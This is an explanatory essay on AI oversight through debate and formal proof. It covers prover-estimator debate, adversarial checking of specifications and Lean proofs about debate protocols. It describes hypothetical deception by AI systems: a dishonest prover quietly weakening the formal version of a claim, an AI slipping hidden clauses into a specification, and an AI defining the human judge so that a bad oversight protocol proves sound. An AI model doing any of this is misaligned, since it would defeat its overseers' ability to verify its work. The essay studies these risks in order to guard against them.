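Proofs and debates need different kinds of work from people, so one task could combine them, using each where it needs less human work. *Neural Interactive Proofs* assumes that formally specifying the task is impractical, but parts of many tasks can be formally specified. The bank's memo may rest on the claim that the new routine never loses a payment, which can be proved, and on the claim that the disruption will be minor, which can't be proved but could be debated.

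*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes combining debate with formal proof. Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and each subclaim splits the same way, for three levels in total. The sensitivity is 10, so Li and colleagues' protocol needs at least as much human work as judging all 1,000 leaves. If Alice can formally prove eight of the ten subclaims in every split, only two remain in each, and the tree shrinks to eight leaves. A person can judge all eight without sampling.

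In exchange, somebody has to compare the formal statements with the ordinary sentences they replace. Seven splits are left, each with eight proved subclaims, which makes 56 statements to check. A dishonest Alice would look for a sentence whose formal version is slightly weaker, such as "never loses a payment" turned into "returns as many payments as it received". Bob could dispute the translation, and the judge would then have to decide whether the two versions mean the same thing.

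This remains a proposal. Arcadia Alignment's debates included arguments about Lean proofs, but did not use proofs to settle them.

### Arguing about the specification

A debate could also help people decide whether a specification says what they meant. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that Robert Moses, the official who reshaped New York, drafted bills with clauses that gave him power, and that nobody noticed the clauses until the bills had passed. Irving argued that the trick would have failed if an equally skilled drafter had been working against Moses. An AI that drafts a specification could do the same thing, and a second AI could be rewarded for finding what the first one slipped in or left out.

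Objections to a specification are unusually easy to test. Bob can write a bad routine and prove that it meets Alice's specification. For example, if the specification asks only for an ordered output, he can offer a routine that always returns an empty list. The kernel checks his proof, and the manager only has to decide whether she would accept such a sorting program, which she can do without knowing any Lean. Bob can also show that a specification is too strict by proving that a good routine fails it. The people who know what the bank needs could then act as overseers, and the bank would need specialists in formal languages mainly to maintain the tools.

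Plain testing would be weaker. Staff could mark 20 sample outputs as right or wrong, and a program could compare their marks with the specification. If the marks and the specification disagree on a tenth of all outputs, 20 random samples will miss the disagreement about 12% of the time. If they disagree only on the rare outputs that a hostile AI intends to exploit, random samples will almost certainly miss it.

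Bob's method also has gaps. As in any debate, his silence is reassuring only if he is capable and trying. He also works within the formal model, so someone has to check what the model leaves out. If it has no network, for example, Bob can't produce a routine that sends payment data to an outside address.

People already audit AI-drafted statements, as the readers of the *VEIL* document do. But the main debate experiments have not tested whether a critic helps people notice a bad specification.

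### Machine-checked proofs about debate

A kernel can also check the theorems about debate protocols, and this is the combination that researchers have carried out. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof that the main protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is complete and sound when people's answers vary at random. In the Lean version, whenever Bob accepts a probability that Alice has stated, the protocol tosses a coin weighted by it, records the result and moves on. The debate ends at the first probability he rejects.

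*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, lists how the Lean version differs from the paper. The Lean version measures time only by the number of questions each player asks the oracle, which is the part that matters for human effort, and it ignores memory. The paper's stability condition compares any two oracles that give similar answers, while the Lean condition fixes one of them, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. In the Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, outside mathematicians had to find such differences themselves.

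Irving called it "a fairly simple theorem" and described the paper as a baby step. In *Outcome indistinguishability*, Irving (2025) announced another building block. Given a collection of tests that try to tell a model's predictions from the truth, the theorem guarantees a fairly small circuit whose predictions none of the tests can tell from the truth by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. The circuit's size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the margin makes it four times as large. Irving needed only to know that such a circuit exists, so he left out how much data it would take to find one.

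A kernel would have rejected the faulty step in the first main theorem about prover-estimator debate. But it could not have shown whether real arguments are stable or whether real judges behave like an oracle, which would take experiments with people.

In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited Lean specialists to work on AI safety by formalising theoretical results and by verifying the ordinary software that safety depends on. He has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to automate much of this theory. He told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a machine can check a proof. People would look for the right definitions, while AI systems would propose conjectures and prove or refute them.

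Under that plan, an AI could help prove that a protocol for overseeing AI is sound, and nobody would have to trust the AI in order to trust the proof. But if the AI also wrote the definitions, it could describe the human judge in a way that makes a bad protocol provably sound, for example by assuming that she never tires and that nothing she reads can sway her. People would have to check that description themselves, with help from anyone who has studied how judges actually behave.
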